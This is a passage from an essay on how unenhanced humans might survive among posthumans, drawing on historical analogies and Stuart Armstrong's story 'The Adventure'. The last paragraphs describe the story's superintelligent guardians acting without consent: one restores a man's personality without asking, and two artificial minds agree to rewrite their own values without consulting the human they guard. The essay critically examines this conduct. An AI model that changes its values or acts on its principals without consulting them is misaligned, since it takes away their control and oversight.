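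Sotala expects every attempt to prevent this to fail and humanity to vanish, possibly within his lifetime. But his argument shows at most which minds will become dominant, and an uncompetitive minority can still survive. The Amish restrict cars, electricity and schooling, yet their numbers in North America have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 today, because they have large families and most of their children stay. They are also protected by a state they don't control, which has made exceptions for them, as when the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in 1972 to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. People who stayed human could probably last a long time on similar terms, as long as the majority kept granting them.

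### What might protect those who stay

Posthumans could reserve some territory for unaugmented people, perhaps the whole Earth, as Moravec imagined. A civilisation spread across the solar system would give up very little by doing this, because the Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light. The sacrifice would be much greater at the beginning, when posthumans lived on Earth too and wanted the same land.

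A reserve for people who stay human would have to last even after somebody found a valuable use for it, and reservations have a poor record of doing so. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. A court eventually ruled that the Sioux deserved compensation, but not until more than a century after the gold was found.

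The best hope may be that posthumans would have selfish reasons to respect human property. If more capable beings could take whatever they liked from less capable ones, every posthuman except the most capable would have something to fear. They might therefore want a rule that protected everyone's property, including ours. This would work best if abilities varied smoothly, as Bostrom expects, with no obvious place to draw a line. A widespread belief in Agar's fourth rank would weaken that motive. Posthumans could then protect one another's property and take ours, much as many white Americans in 1800 fiercely defended property rights while owning slaves.

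Another arrangement would make everyone enhance themselves slowly. Small steps would keep the gap between the most and least enhanced narrow for longer, so that they could still share schools, courts and humor. Limiting the gap might work better than limiting the speed. For example, nobody could take a new step until everyone who wanted the last one had been able to get it. Such a rule would last only if all the major powers enforced it, and a single country that cheated could gain a great deal. The rule would also help people who were hesitating more than people who had decided never to change, because those who never changed would still eventually fall behind.

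A right to become human again would make the first steps less frightening. It would require technology that could reverse each change, and those who returned would need a home, an income and other unaugmented people to live among. But people whose values had changed might never want to return.

A woman could guard against this by agreeing in advance to become human again automatically after a year. She would then decide whether to go back, as an ordinary human with some memory of being posthuman. But if the posthuman begged to stay as she was when the year ended, the clinic would have to overrule a person of at least equal status and probably better judgement. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the trial lasted an afternoon, before she had built a life she could lose.

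Stuart Armstrong's short story "The Adventure" describes a world with most of these protections and adds guardians. Grant, an old man who arranged to be frozen when he died, wakes up in a simulated world overseen by superintelligences called the Powers. A few unaltered humans still live there. Each has a Guardian Angel, a wiser mind that stops anyone from exploiting them and removes rhetorical tricks they couldn't resist from political speeches. Grant's granddaughter, who has become vastly more intelligent, has chosen a way of life also called Guardian Angel. She keeps her attention mainly on her ordinary personality, and the rest of her mind advises it.

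Rights in this world depend on staying roughly human. Anyone who changes too much stops counting as a person, and the Powers may then use what is left as they see fit. This reverses Agar's worry, since the most capable minds protect the least capable and give no special status to strange new ones. This rule would suit people who stayed human very well, but it would be harsh on a posthuman who had merely become unfamiliar and could still suffer.

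The guardians also interfere. Grant insists on full control over his own mind and sensibly starts by making himself a little more cautious. Once he is more cautious, he decides he needs more caution still, and he is soon cowering in a fortress hundreds of kilometres long. His granddaughter restores his old personality without asking, and he admits afterwards that she was right. Most readers will probably agree with him, but she had predicted both the breakdown and the admission, so his agreement is not much of a check on her.

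It is also unclear whether anything in the story protects a person who wants to stay as he is. Early on, Grant feels tired and nervous about exploring the new world and suggests waiting until tomorrow. Then he notices a sweet labelled "Energy and confidence", eats it and goes ahead. Nobody forces him, but the sweet removes the feelings that made him hesitate. By the end he is close to superintelligence and seems delighted about it. A guardian who wanted to keep the choice open would have put the sweets away until the next day.

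Guardians like these would last only if they stayed loyal for as long as there were humans to guard and something stopped stronger minds from overpowering them. Armstrong stipulates that the Powers are benevolent and unbeatable, but the guardians' values can still change. Within an hour of coming into existence, the mind that will become Grant's guardian meets another artificial mind that wants humans to be more independent of the Powers. The two work out a weighted compromise and rewrite their values to match it. They do not consult Grant, though the change may well be good for him.
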